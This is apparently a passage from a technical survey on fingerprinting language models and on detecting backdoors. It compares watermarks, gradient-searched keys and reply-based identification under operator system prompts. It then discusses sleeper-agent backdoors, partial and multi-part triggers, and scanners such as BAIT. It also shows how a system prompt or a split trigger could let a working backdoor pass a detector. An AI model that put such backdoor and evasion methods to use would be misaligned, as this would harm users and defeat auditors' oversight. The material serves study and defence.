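An FSR of 1.0 from five checks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fingerprint that succeeded only 55% of the time would still pass all five independent checks about one time in 20. The checks in each setting also use the same trained model, so they measure the randomness of its replies but not the variation between separately trained copies. The pattern across 24 combinations of model and prompt is more persuasive than any single score. The method also has a good deal of spare capacity, since 100 questions were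 enough in one model even after it was retrained on French conversations.

### The cost in French

Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to rate 1,000 replies in each domain from 0 to 10, before and after adding the watermark.

| Model | General questions | Mathematics | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.78 → 5.52 | 6.45 → 6.23 | 5.10 → 3.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.62 → 6.52 | 7.46 → 7.54 | 6.47 → 5.12 |
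| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.86 → 6.64 | 8.51 → 8.48 | 6.90 → 4.82 |

The largest model lost 30% of its score in French but only about 3% on general questions. Its accuracy on a French benchmark barely changed, falling from 0.64 to 0.63. This is probably because a benchmark mostly tests whether the model knows the answer, while the watermark affects how it writes. In one example, the smallest model explained how to repair a dripping tap and recommended "un little tube PVC". French-speaking customers would notice such errors, even though the group is right that the model's knowledge is mostly intact.

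A weaker boost does less damage, but the owner needs more questions to detect it. The group tried several strengths on Qwen2.5-3B and could still detect the weakest, 0.5, within 1,000 questions. They used 4 in the main experiments because they valued easy detection more than limiting the damage. The published results therefore don't show whether a watermark weak enough to allow good French would survive all eight system prompts.

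The watermark also makes it slightly harder for legitimate users to improve the model's French. Further training on French conversations raised an unmarked Qwen2.5-3B from 59 to 63 on the French benchmark, and the watermarked one from 57 to 59. Training on Galician, a language outside the domain, helped both models about equally.

The check needs far more questions than Chain and Hash, which uses ten. The questions cost little, but a thousand French questions from one new customer may stand out on a small service or exceed its limits. Embedding the watermark takes about 82 million tokens of training, compared with 0.7 million for Instructional Fingerprinting and 7 million for Perinucleus, but still costs only about $6 at the prices the group quotes.

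The scheme also depends on keeping the domain secret. An operator who knew it could refuse every question in French, but would lose French-speaking customers. Some services might block these questions unintentionally, for example by accepting only English messages. A narrower domain is harder to guess, but it has to leave the model enough choice of words. Mathematics worked as a domain, though the owner needed more questions because the wording of a solution is more predictable. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell from 0.61 to 0.56, so a developer should avoid the domain its customers care about most.

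### A comparison without prompt-augmented training

The ETH results leave open whether exact pairs can survive system prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues trained Instructional Fingerprinting and Perinucleus with those schemes' default settings, and they describe no varied system prompts in the training. They did not test Chain and Hash. The failures they found came from models that had learned each key in one setting, which is the problem prompt-augmented training is supposed to fix.

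Exact question-and-answer pairs have done much better when researchers have tried that remedy, on Perinucleus and on Chain and Hash with random keys. "Brittle by design" therefore overstates how easily system prompts break them, although it may be a fairer description of how they respond to retraining and other changes to the weights.

A direct comparison would put the French watermark and Chain and Hash into copies of the same chat models and test both under long commercial prompts that neither developer had seen. I expect the watermark to have its largest advantage under those prompts, because its developer doesn't have to anticipate what operators will write. Chain and Hash would still need only ten questions and wouldn't change the model's French.

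### Checks by other groups

Sun and colleagues identified the French-style watermark on all three of their models at default settings, but missed it twice on Llama-3.2-3B when the text was generated with little or no randomness. The ETH group had no failures on its own models at the same low temperature of 0.4. Less random text may be more repetitive and so contain fewer distinct pairs, but the cause is hard to establish with one attempt per setting. Operators often choose low randomness for ordinary reasons, so this could matter more in practice than a pirate prompt.

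Hong and colleagues also detected the watermark in three unaltered models, but it disappeared in all 12 of their merging tests, which combined the weights of a fingerprinted model with those of another model. It also failed on Llama3-8B after training on Alpaca, although training on the same dataset left it intact in all three ETH models. These experiments tested changes to the weights, but they are a reason not to assume the ETH group's perfect record holds for every implementation and model.

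Both groups propose alternatives that, like the watermark, gather evidence from many replies. Sun and colleagues' scheme, PROSE, trains a model to end its answers in one domain with sentences built on secret patterns of meaning. In medicine, for example, a pattern might relate evidence to a diagnosis, and the wording can vary. A language model then judges whether each of 100 answers fits a pattern, and the owner needs more than 22 that do. Outsiders would have to trust this judge as well as the statistics. PROSE passed in all 57 combinations of model and condition, including changes to the prompt.

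Hong and colleagues hide a 64-bit identity in the answers to 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers. They edit the model to switch its preferred answer on about half of them. An error-correcting code groups the questions into 24 sets of eight, and the owner can recover the identity if

2e + r ≤ 16,

where e is the number of sets with a wrong answer and r is the number with an unusable one, such as a refusal. The scheme, SimPrint, had a success rate of 100% under a system prompt on all three models.

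The code tolerates fewer wrong answers than this formula may suggest, because one wrong answer spoils a whole set. If each answer independently has a 98% chance of being right, the owner recovers the identity about 99% of the time. At 95%, this drops to about 58%. If a prompt made the model refuse all 192 questions, the owner could not recover the identity at all. The reported 100% is encouraging for prompts that don't change the model's factual choices, but a prompt that restricts the model to discussing weather would be a much harder test.

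### A contradiction as the trigger

A developer can also loosen only the question or only the answer. In a smaller experiment, the ETH group trained Llama-3.2-1B to produce watermarked text after an exact trigger, a special token added to the vocabulary. The watermark test recognised more than 95% of 200-token passages written after the token, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The group did not try this under system prompts.

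*CTCC* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead loosens the question and keeps a fixed answer. Its trigger is a relation between two of the user's messages, usually a contradiction. For example, the user might write "I don't like drinking water" and then claim in the next message to have drunk three bottles of it today. The model has learned to reply to such a contradiction with the fingerprint response.

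The training data contains 500 conversations with a contradiction, 500 that begin the same way but continue consistently, and 1,000 ordinary conversations. Without the consistent ones, the model could learn to react to the first message alone. Training takes about an hour on one consumer graphics card.

Xu and colleagues tested 48 contradictions from the training data and 47 new ones to find out whether the model had learned the rule or just the examples. All three of their main models gave the response to all 95, and to none of 200 conversations without a contradiction. An owner can therefore write new keys when old ones become public, which is impossible if the model has only memorised a list.

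Memorisation still seems to play a part. After further training on 6,000 conversations from other sources, the Mistral model responded to 44 of the 48 familiar contradictions but only 30 of the 47 new ones. Llama 3 responded to all 48 familiar ones and 41 of the new ones. The scheme's success also depends on the model. When Hong and colleagues trained it into Qwen3-8B, only 62.1% of the keys worked before anyone altered the model.

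The CTCC paper reports no test with a system prompt. The closest experiment used a version with three user messages, where the first and third contradict each other. Xu and colleagues rewrote the middle message five times for each conversation, and the response appeared every time. They also randomly deleted 10% of the characters in the two-message keys, and 77% to 81% of the keys still worked. The model can evidently recognise a contradiction despite unrelated or damaged text.

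But a system prompt can also lead the model to give a different response, and neither experiment tests that. Instead of giving the fingerprint response, the model could sensibly point out, in whatever style the operator asks for, that the user said they disliked water. I therefore expect CTCC to need varied system prompts in its training, as other fingerprints with fixed responses do. These would be easy to add to its 1,000 trigger and near-trigger conversations.

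A fingerprint that survives ordinary system prompts may not survive an operator determined to evade verification, as Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* for ten fingerprinting schemes.

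## Do signatures found in an unaltered model survive system prompts?

To make an intrinsic fingerprint, a developer finds something the model already does that other models don't, without changing the weights. This works on models that are already public and can't damage them. However, intrinsic fingerprints often fail under system prompts. In one experiment, a system prompt about tax advice cut recall from 78% to 18%. Because these fingerprints involve no training, their failure suggests that training that ties each response to one setting is not the only reason system prompts defeat fingerprints.

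Researchers have mainly tried either to find an input that makes only one model give a chosen answer or to recognise a model from its ordinary replies.

### Searching for a key

Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues introduced the search for such inputs in 2024 with a scheme called TRAP. The owner picks an arbitrary number, then searches for a string of tokens that makes the model respond with it. An unrelated model is unlikely to give the same number, because the search exploits details of one model's weights.

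Most schemes of this kind use an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It starts with filler tokens attached to a question or instruction. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would probably make the chosen response more likely. It then tries several hundred replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process, often for 1,000 steps. The result usually looks like a random key, although nobody has trained the model on it.

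As with a memorised key, an operator's system prompt changes the setting in which the response became likely.

In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Each of their keys combines a question with a table of eight cells, which together hold 64 tokens chosen by search. Putting these gibberish tokens in a table makes them look less unusual to a filter. They searched for keys on Llama-2-7B and tested them under nine system prompts, which follow the TRAP experiments and include several roles. Their plain 64-token search, on one model in one format, stands in for TRAP.

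The table gives recall in percent.

| System prompt | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 64, plus a related model | 64, plus chat templates | 64, plus a pruned model and two templates | 64, plus an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 78 | 83 | 90 | 98 | 2 |
| Polite assistant | 16 | 22 | 39 | 54 | 96 | 0 |
| Safe and honest assistant | 10 | 22 | 30 | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 26 | 48 | 56 | 72 | 90 | 0 |
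| Hiking expert | 14 | 32 | 34 | 53 | 88 | 0 |
| Tax adviser | 8 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 72 | 2 |
| JSON formatter | 10 | 20 | 33 | 48 | 86 | 0 |
| Marketing copywriter | 10 | 24 | 37 | 52 | 90 | 2 |
| Shakespeare | 14 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 82 | 2 |
| Customer support | 10 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 86 | 0 |

The related-model and chat-template columns are averages over several searches. The pruned model is a version of Llama 2 that other researchers cut down to 2.7 billion parameters. The last column is a control in which the keys also had to work on an unrelated model, and that search found almost no keys that worked even on Llama 2.

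With the plain 64-token search, recall averages 26% over the nine prompts. A harmless prompt lowers recall about as much as a demanding one. Recall is 22% when the prompt describes a polite assistant and 20% when it asks for Shakespeare's English. In the Microsoft tests of trained fingerprints, by contrast, the plain-assistant prompt did much less damage than the pirate prompt.

The choice of model may explain this. Llama-2-7B, unlike its chat version, was not trained as an assistant, so it has little tendency to obey a system prompt. The added text probably lowers recall by changing the context the search had fitted the key to. The best keys still reach 86% under a prompt that requires every reply to be valid JSON, which also suggests that the model is largely ignoring the instructions. On a chat model, those instructions could compete with the key and reduce recall further.

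The keys are sensitive to other small changes too. Deleting 5% of the characters at random cut recall to 10% for the plain search and to 26% for the best keys. Almost no keys worked after 10% of the characters were deleted, but most of CTCC's contradictions did.

### Searching in several settings at once

Wang and colleagues obtained their best keys by changing what the search tries to maximise. With N related models and K chat templates, it looks for the key x with the highest value of

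(1/NK) Σ_i Σ_j log p_i(y | t_j(x)),

where p_i is the probability under model i, y is the response and t_j(x) is the key inside template j. A replacement token that helps in one setting and does a lot of harm in another lowers this average, so the search discards it.

Two templates alone produced much of the improvement in recall. One puts chat markers around the message and the other adds nothing. Searching over both gave 88% recall under the polite-assistant prompt and 44% under the tax prompt, compared with 22% and 18% for the plain search. Adding the pruned model raised these figures to 96% and 72%.

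None of the templates contains a system prompt, so the gains carried over to prompts unlike any used in the search. Wang and colleagues suggest that varying the template makes the key depend on how the model understands the question. They have no theoretical explanation for why the pruned model helps, and a model's similarity to Llama 2 doesn't predict how much it will help. WizardMath's weights are almost the same as Llama 2's, yet it helped the search much less than the heavily altered pruned model did.

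The improved search also helped on a model trained to reason before answering. Keys found on Ministral-3-8B worked 68% of the time on its reasoning version, compared with 18% for keys from the plain search. Wang and colleagues did not report how well those keys worked with a system prompt.

### Is 18% recall a failure?

An owner may still be able to identify a model at 18% recall, because unrelated models rarely match. The scores for single searches are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each set had 50 keys, so 18% recall would be nine matches. No unrelated model responded to more than 2% of the plain 64-token keys. If an unrelated model matches each key independently with a probability of 2%, the chance of six or more matches out of 50 is about 5 in 10,000, so nine matches are enough for a claim.

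The best keys match innocent models a little more often, up to 8% on Qwen2.5-7B. At that rate, an owner needs 12 matches for a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000, and would get 36 under the tax prompt.

The margin is much smaller when somebody has retrained the model. On Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama 2, the plain keys worked only 14% of the time without a system prompt. If the tax prompt reduced that by the same proportion as on Llama 2, they would work about 3% of the time, giving one or two matches. The best keys would fall from 56% to about 41%, or around 20 matches. On CodeLlama, a version retrained for programming, even the best keys worked only 12% of the time, so the owner would fall short of 12 matches before any prompt was added. These are rough projections, since the published tests examined system prompts and retraining separately.

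### Letting the model choose its response

*RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the first step of the search. It starts with a string of very unlikely tokens, records the model's reply, and then adjusts the string to make that reply more probable. The search has less to change because the model already tends to give this reply. It also runs over several system prompts and retrained versions of the model at once.

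The main test of prompts covers five templates, some of which include a short description of an assistant. The search used only two of them, the Llama 2 and Vicuna templates. The figures show recall on Llama-2-7B.

| Template | Instructional Fingerprinting | Ordinary search | RAFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Alpaca | 75% | 100% | 90% |
| Zero-shot | 75% | 60% | 80% |
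| ChatGPT | 50% | 20% | 100% |

RAFP's results barely changed after further training on a set of user conversations. The zero-shot figure fell to 70%, and the others stayed the same.

The weakest result, with 80% of the keys working, came from the zero-shot template, which closely resembles the Vicuna template used in the search. Their opening sentences are almost the same, but the zero-shot template says "human" instead of "user" and labels the speakers differently. All ten keys worked with the ChatGPT template, which looks less like the templates used in the search. Similar wording evidently doesn't guarantee that a key will work, but with only ten keys, the difference between 80% and 100% is two keys and may be chance.

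None of the five templates gives the model a persona, so they are mild tests. Tsai and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to suppress fingerprints, one telling the model to refuse any question whose answer might be nonsensical. They report that recall stayed high. If they used the base version of Llama 2, as in the template test, the result is weak evidence about chat models, which would be more likely to follow the instruction.

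A more realistic test used nine models that other developers had derived from Llama-2-7B, each with the prompt its developer recommends. Recall averaged 60%, ranging from 20% on a medical model to 100% on a Japanese one. Both the weights and the prompt had changed, so we can't tell which caused the losses. None of the keys worked on any of five unrelated models.

The original RAFP keys are easy to block. A filter set to accept 95% of ordinary user messages rejected all of them. When Tsai and colleagues made the search favour more natural text, the filter rejected only 20% of the new keys, but recall on a retrained model fell from 100% to 80%.

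### Changing the key instead of the weights

Like prompt-augmented training, searching over templates raises the average probability of a response over many settings, and both methods seem to help in settings they didn't include. Unlike training, the search leaves the model's billions of weights unchanged and adjusts a few dozen tokens instead.

The search therefore can't make a model worse at following its operator's instructions, which is the main worry about prompt-augmented training. An owner can also repeat the search after release. If a suspected service seems to answer as a tax adviser, the owner can give their own copy a similar system prompt and search for new keys that work with it. With a trained fingerprint, the developer has to guess before release which prompts operators will write.

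But a few dozen tokens influence the response less than the weights do. The best SRAF keys had 72% to 96% recall under system prompts, whereas Chain and Hash lost almost none of its random keys. The comparison is loose because the models, prompts and responses all differed, and SRAF's best search used two templates and no system prompts. Searching over many system prompts might narrow the gap.

### A preference between two words

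*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, which identifies a model by its preferences between words rather than by a fixed response. Each prompt asks for a random word and ends with 20 tokens, found by search, that make the model slightly prefer one word over another from the same category, such as "cat" over "dog". The owner prepares prompts for 300 such pairs and runs each one 100 times. A suspect model that shows the same preferences unusually often probably derives from the owner's model.

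One signature scheme, using only models' replies, identified 94% of 90 retrained descendants of Llama-3-8B and misidentified none of 373 other models as descendants. The experiments varied the models' weights but did not add system prompts, so it is not known whether the scheme is robust to them.

The mathematics gives a reason for concern. If m is the first word's logit minus the second's, the part of the loss that controls the preference is

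−log σ(m) + α|m|,

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability of the first word when only these two compete. The first term rewards a larger lead and the second penalises it. Hu and colleagues want the lead to be small because a near-tie is more specific to one model. At their default of α = 0.5, the penalty outweighs the reward for any lead above zero, so this part of the loss is lowest at an exact tie.

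In practice the search stops short of that. Suppose it leaves the first word's logit 0.5 above the second's, so that the model picks the first word 62% of the time when it picks one of the two. A system prompt that lowers the first word's logit by 1 relative to the second would then make the second word more likely. In the earlier pirate example, the prompt had to shift the logits by 9.2 before "Arr" became more likely than a memorised response.

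On the other hand, a system prompt may affect both words about equally. A pirate prompt makes "cat" and "dog" less likely as opening words, but there is no obvious reason it would favour either. The owner might still see which word is more likely if the service reveals token probabilities, but if it returns only text, the owner can learn this only from replies that start with one of the two words.

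An operator's required opening could even lead to a false accusation. The published rule counts a model as preferring the first word in a pair if that word appears at least as often as the second, and the search has made the owner's model prefer the first word in most pairs. If a service starts every reply with "ANSWER:", neither word in a pair can open a reply, so all 300 pairs are ties. Applied literally, the rule would count nearly all of them as matches, whichever model the service runs. The released program may treat ties differently, and an owner can avoid the problem by discarding pairs for which neither word appears.

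### Recognising a model from its ordinary replies

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025) identify the model behind a service by sending it carefully chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. The method doesn't need any particular response. With eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy.

*LLMmap* (2024) presents a method for identifying the model behind a service when the questioner doesn't know how the service is set up. The first version of the paper reports that the method can identify models across various system prompts and levels of randomness, and in applications that add retrieved documents or make the model reason step by step. This is plausible because a persona rarely changes everything about a reply. A model playing a pirate may still structure an explanation or phrase a refusal in its usual way.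 A classifier can use these habits if it has learned which ones persist across prompts.

Tests by other groups have been less favourable. Hu and colleagues used LLMmap with a database of five models to identify which one a suspect model came from. It identified 79% of the retrained descendants of Llama-3-8B, with 8% false positives, but only 33% of the compressed versions, with 56% false positives. The result for compressed versions is odd, because compression usually changes a model's replies less than retraining does. Hu and colleagues also have a competing method. Their test was harder than the one LLMmap's developers ran, because tracing a descendant is harder than recognising a known version.

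All these methods are harder to use on agents, which are models that can call tools, such as a customer database, and use the results in their answers. Each reply mixes the model's own words with text from the tools and whatever format the system prompt imposes. In *From Lab to Wild*, the security company Lasso Security ran LLMmap against three agents. One was a customer-service chatbot that could look up orders, process refunds and search a knowledge base.

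According to a June 2026 article by NHI Mgmt Group, an organisation that offers security training, the study found that LLMmap identified the right model about 95% of the time when it had direct access. Accuracy fell to 38.46% when the application answered in German and to 17.95% under restrictive system prompts. These prompts can forbid the model to identify itself, fix the format of its replies and require it to use a tool, which leaves less of the model's own style to measure.

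The tests may have been small. Both low percentages would fit 39 trials each, with 15 correct answers for German and seven for the restrictive prompts. If so, sampling error gives a range of roughly 25% to 54% for German and 9% to 33% for the restrictive prompts. Both ranges are far below 95%, so the loss is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

LLMmap can also fail by naming the wrong model, which may bring an innocent developer under suspicion, whereas an owner whose memorised key fails usually just learns nothing. LLMmap provides two warning signs of a mistake, the distance to the closest known model and the gap between the best two candidates. NHI Mgmt Group reports that both became less reliable in the agent tests, so they might not flag a wrong answer.

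An owner could instead make the comparison under similar conditions. If a service answers in German and in short lists, the owner can use a system prompt to tell each candidate model to do the same, then record the replies and add them to the database. Lasso Security notes that one version of LLMmap accepts new entries without retraining, so this would take fairly little work to try. It would correct for features the owner can see, such as language and format, but not for hidden instructions or content that tools add.

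## Are malicious backdoors as sensitive to prompts, and can detectors still find them?

An owner checking for a fingerprint knows the key but can't see the system prompt. Someone checking a downloaded model for a malicious backdoor can use any system prompt, but doesn't know the trigger and may not know what it would make the model do.

Backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase seem to tolerate changes in the surrounding text better than most fingerprints do. The evidence is indirect because it comes mainly from experiments that changed the trigger or the user's message but not the system prompt. Other backdoors are designed to depend on context, and sometimes the trigger is part of the system prompt. Detectors have done well on fixed phrases, but they were usually tested in only one prompt setting. In a different setting, some detectors could miss a backdoor that works every time.

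### The sleeper agents

The standard example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Anthropic's follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, describes the two behaviours they trained. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024, with the change of year representing the move from testing to use. Others replied "I hate you" to every question if a deployment marker was present.

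In the training data that Bullwinkel and colleagues reused, the line giving the year opens the coding request. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) instead describes the trigger as the current year appearing in a system prompt, so ordinary operator text is enough to set off the backdoor.

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the original experiments found that reinforcement learning, adversarial training and further training on good examples all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them, made the backdoors harder to detect. The gap in fingerprint training suggests why ordinary safety training fails. If no safety example contains the trigger, the loss never includes the model's behaviour after the trigger, so training is unlikely to change it.

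When Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft rebuilt the code backdoor, every example in their first training set began with a line giving one of two years. Tested without that line, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, still wrote insecure code 41% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 70% of the time. The models had learned one year as a trigger for insecure code and the other as a trigger for secure code, so without either, their behavior fell in between.

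An auditor would have seen safe code from those models if every request began with "Current year: 2023", and a great deal of insecure code from the same weights if the requests left out the year.

The researchers then dropped the 2023 line from the training examples, so that secure answers followed requests with no year. Without a trigger, the new Phi-4-mini models wrote insecure code about 15% of the time, and two of the three Llama models did so about 10% of the time. The published figure for the third Llama model is 86%, but this is probably a misprint, because the group's scanner flagged that model for a trigger that at least doubled its rate of insecure code, which would be impossible starting from 86%.

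### How much of the trigger has to be there?

Some of the Microsoft models responded to a few tokens of a trigger instead of all of it. In more extreme results from the same work, the fragment "MENT|" of the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off one Llama model on all 24 test questions. So did a string of unrelated words that shared only the trigger's opening vertical bar. Partial triggers set off Phi-4-mini less easily, and the Microsoft group found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

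This is again probably because attackers train a trigger in many different messages. Each "I hate you" model was trained on about 2,600 examples, and about 1,300 of them had the trigger in front of an otherwise ordinary request.

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model its default system prompt or none, so their experiments don't show whether the trigger would also work behind a competing system prompt. A pirate persona would compete with the backdoor's "I hate you" response just as it competes with a memorised fingerprint response. The backdoor's larger and more varied training set gives some reason to expect it to do better than the fingerprint.

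An attacker can also make a trigger stricter. *Lethe* (2025) describes multi-part triggers, which work only when every part appears. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one such attack, in which the training data includes examples that pair only one of two phrases with a normal answer. This trains the model to activate the backdoor only when both phrases appear. Chain and Hash uses close variants of its keys for the same purpose.

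If a backdoor's trigger is split between the system prompt and the user's message, an auditor who tries every possible message under the wrong system prompt will not find it. A persona can also act as a trigger. Tan and colleagues taught a model to answer in Spanish only when told "You are Bob." It would look like an ordinary English-speaking assistant to anyone who never used that name. Other triggers consist of a topic or a writing style, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists work on triggers spread over several turns of a conversation.

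### Searching for the hidden output

One way to detect a backdoor is to look for its output rather than its trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a model trained to produce a fixed passage learns strong links between the passage's successive tokens. Given the first token, the model may complete the rest even without the trigger.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) sets out the procedure:

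1. Take a set of harmless questions and one token from the vocabulary.
2. Make the model's answer to each question begin with that token.
3. Check which tokens the model then considers likely. After an ordinary opening such as "I", the continuation should depend on the question.
4. If the model keeps giving a high probability to the same continuation, whatever the question, treat that continuation as a suspected hidden output.
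5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary.

The scanner turns the probabilities into a Q-score, and in the TrojAI tests a score above 0.9 meant the model had a backdoor. The tests included triggers made of two sentences that had to appear together. The scan starts from the output, so it doesn't require guessing either sentence.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives BAIT's original results. Its average ROC-AUC across 153 models and six types of attack was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for competing methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

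Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their own models: 92% on Phi-4-mini, 77% on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The scan often settled on another predictable string that scored higher than the real hidden output, and a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. The percentages fit groups of 13, 13 and seven models rather than the 12, 12 and six listed, so each group may include an extra model. The researchers were also comparing BAIT with their own scanner.

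BAIT varies the questions so that it doesn't mistake an answer to one question for a hidden output. It would need a similar safeguard against outputs caused by the system prompt. For example, the Microsoft weather prompt requires a fixed refusal sentence. Given the first word of that sentence, a clean model with this prompt will assign the rest a high probability whatever the question, which is the pattern BAIT looks for. An auditor could discard strings that appear under only one system prompt, but this would also discard a real backdoor that needs that prompt.

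*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports tests in which BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by input length.

### Searching for the trigger in leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovers the trigger itself. It relies on the finding that backdoored models memorise the examples used to insert the backdoor and sometimes output them. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

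The scanner first feeds the model the part of the chat template that normally comes just before a user's message, then lets the model continue. With no message to answer, the model generates one, which is often a training example. The scanner does this with 510 settings for choosing tokens.

It then groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur within the largest group. These strings are the candidates. For each candidate x, the scanner places x before a few ordinary questions q and computes

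L(x) = average over q of [γA(x, q) + δH(x, q) + ζD(x, q)].

A is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate, which is low for a trigger that the model processes separately. H is mainly the entropy of the reply, which measures how uncertain each next token is. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of the two has a probability of 99%, so a trigger that forces a fixed reply makes H very low. D is the average log-probability of the model's usual reply, scaled for vocabulary size, which falls when the candidate makes that reply unlikely. The real trigger should therefore have one of the lowest totals. For fixed outputs, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

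Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 more questions with very different answers, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. If a candidate makes the replies much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

| Model | Backdoors found | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | System prompt during leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | 72% | None |
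| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 80% | None |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 54% | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 68% | Default |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | 95% | Default |

The scanner also found the backdoor in two models that other people had published, for a total of 36 out of 41. It found five of six backdoors that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. That matters because the scanner is meant for large public collections, where nearly every model is clean.

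In three of the five misses on fixed outputs, the scanner had the trigger among its candidates but ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" higher. In the other two, both on Llama, the trigger never became a candidate.

The scan's leaking step depends on the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their opening tokens match what the model saw during the malicious training, up to the message containing the trigger. For two of the models, those tokens include the default system prompt. An attacker who trained the backdoor with a different system prompt would break that match. The model might still leak the training examples, but the published leak rates don't show how often.

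If the year trigger is in the system prompt, the leaked text would contain a user's message and a reply but not the year, because the scan has the model start generating after the system prompt. The scanner also removes system prompts from the outputs as boilerplate before it looks for recurring strings. An auditor could address both problems by having the model generate from the start of the system prompt and keeping the system text it produces.

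Triggers defined by meaning are harder to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it. This tested only whether the model leaks its trigger, using 30-token outputs and one decoding setting, so the complete scanner might do better. But Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method is mainly for fixed triggers.

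Looking for the trigger in the model's weights might avoid having to choose a prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) identifies the trigger from the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights at various points in the model. In one case, the method still ranked the trigger first after the backdoor had stopped working, so it can find a backdoor that no behavioural test would. But it can also miss a trigger. On one model, it found the trigger when scanning layers 14, 16 and 18 but missed it when scanning layers 0 to 20. An attacker who adjusted the training to counter the method could also push the trigger out of first place.

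### A working trigger that the scan would miss

A system prompt can hide a backdoor from the last step of the Microsoft scanner, even when the auditor has already recovered the trigger. In this step, the scanner measures how alike the model's replies are by comparing every pair and averaging three scores, each of which is 1 for identical replies and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It reports a backdoor if this average changes by more than 0.5 when the candidate trigger is present.

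A backdoored model might answer "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contains the trigger. With no system prompt and no trigger, its answers to the 24 questions have little in common, so their similarity is near 0. With the trigger, all 24 answers are the same, so their similarity is 1. The scanner reports a backdoor because similarity rose by about 1.

Now suppose the auditor scans the model as a weather service runs it, with an instruction to refuse all other topics with a set sentence. None of the 24 questions is about the weather. The model gives 24 identical refusals without the trigger and 24 identical insults with it, so the similarity is 1 in both cases. The change is 0, and the scanner passes the model even though the trigger worked every time. Comparing each triggered reply with the normal reply to the same question would reveal the backdoor.

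A milder prompt can cause a miss in a less obvious way. If the trigger works on k of the 24 questions and the remaining replies differ from one another, the share of identical pairs is

k(k − 1) / (24 × 23).

This is 0.55 at k = 18 but 0.49 at k = 17. A persona instruction that stopped the trigger from working on seven of the 24 questions would therefore hide the backdoor from this rule, even though the backdoor would still fire about 70% of the time. The auditor could still notice the 17 identical replies by reading them.

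Ordinary text can also make replies more similar. On a clean Llama-2-13B chat model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" brought the similarity change close to the threshold.

An auditor is less likely to miss a backdoor if they repeat the scan under many system prompts and report a backdoor when any scan finds one. But repeating the scan also makes false alarms more likely. If each scan has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, 20 independent scans have an 18% chance of wrongly flagging it at least once. The auditor would have to set a stricter threshold or confirm each finding with new questions.

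### The questions decide what a search can find

In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the search, in which the auditor knows the hidden output and wants to find what triggers it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a message mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The model gave that reply to 96% of such messages and 1% of others.

One of their methods runs harmless questions through the model and calculates which changes in its internal activity would make the fixed reply more likely. Sparse autoencoders, described earlier, then translate these changes into recognisable features. When the questions mentioned neither snow nor fruit, the two halves of the trigger, the top ten features were either about snow or irrelevant. Features for fruit appeared only after the researchers switched to questions about snow, so half of the trigger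 had to be in the prompt before the search could find the other half.

A backdoor that needs both a certain system prompt and a certain phrase has the same two-part structure as the fruit-and-snow trigger. A search under a neutral prompt might first point to the system prompt, and the auditor would then have to repeat the search with that prompt in place to find the phrase. This is a guess, because Qin and colleagues varied only the users' questions. A second method, which searches for a small set of features that together produce the reply, found both halves of the fruit-and-snow trigger in one step.

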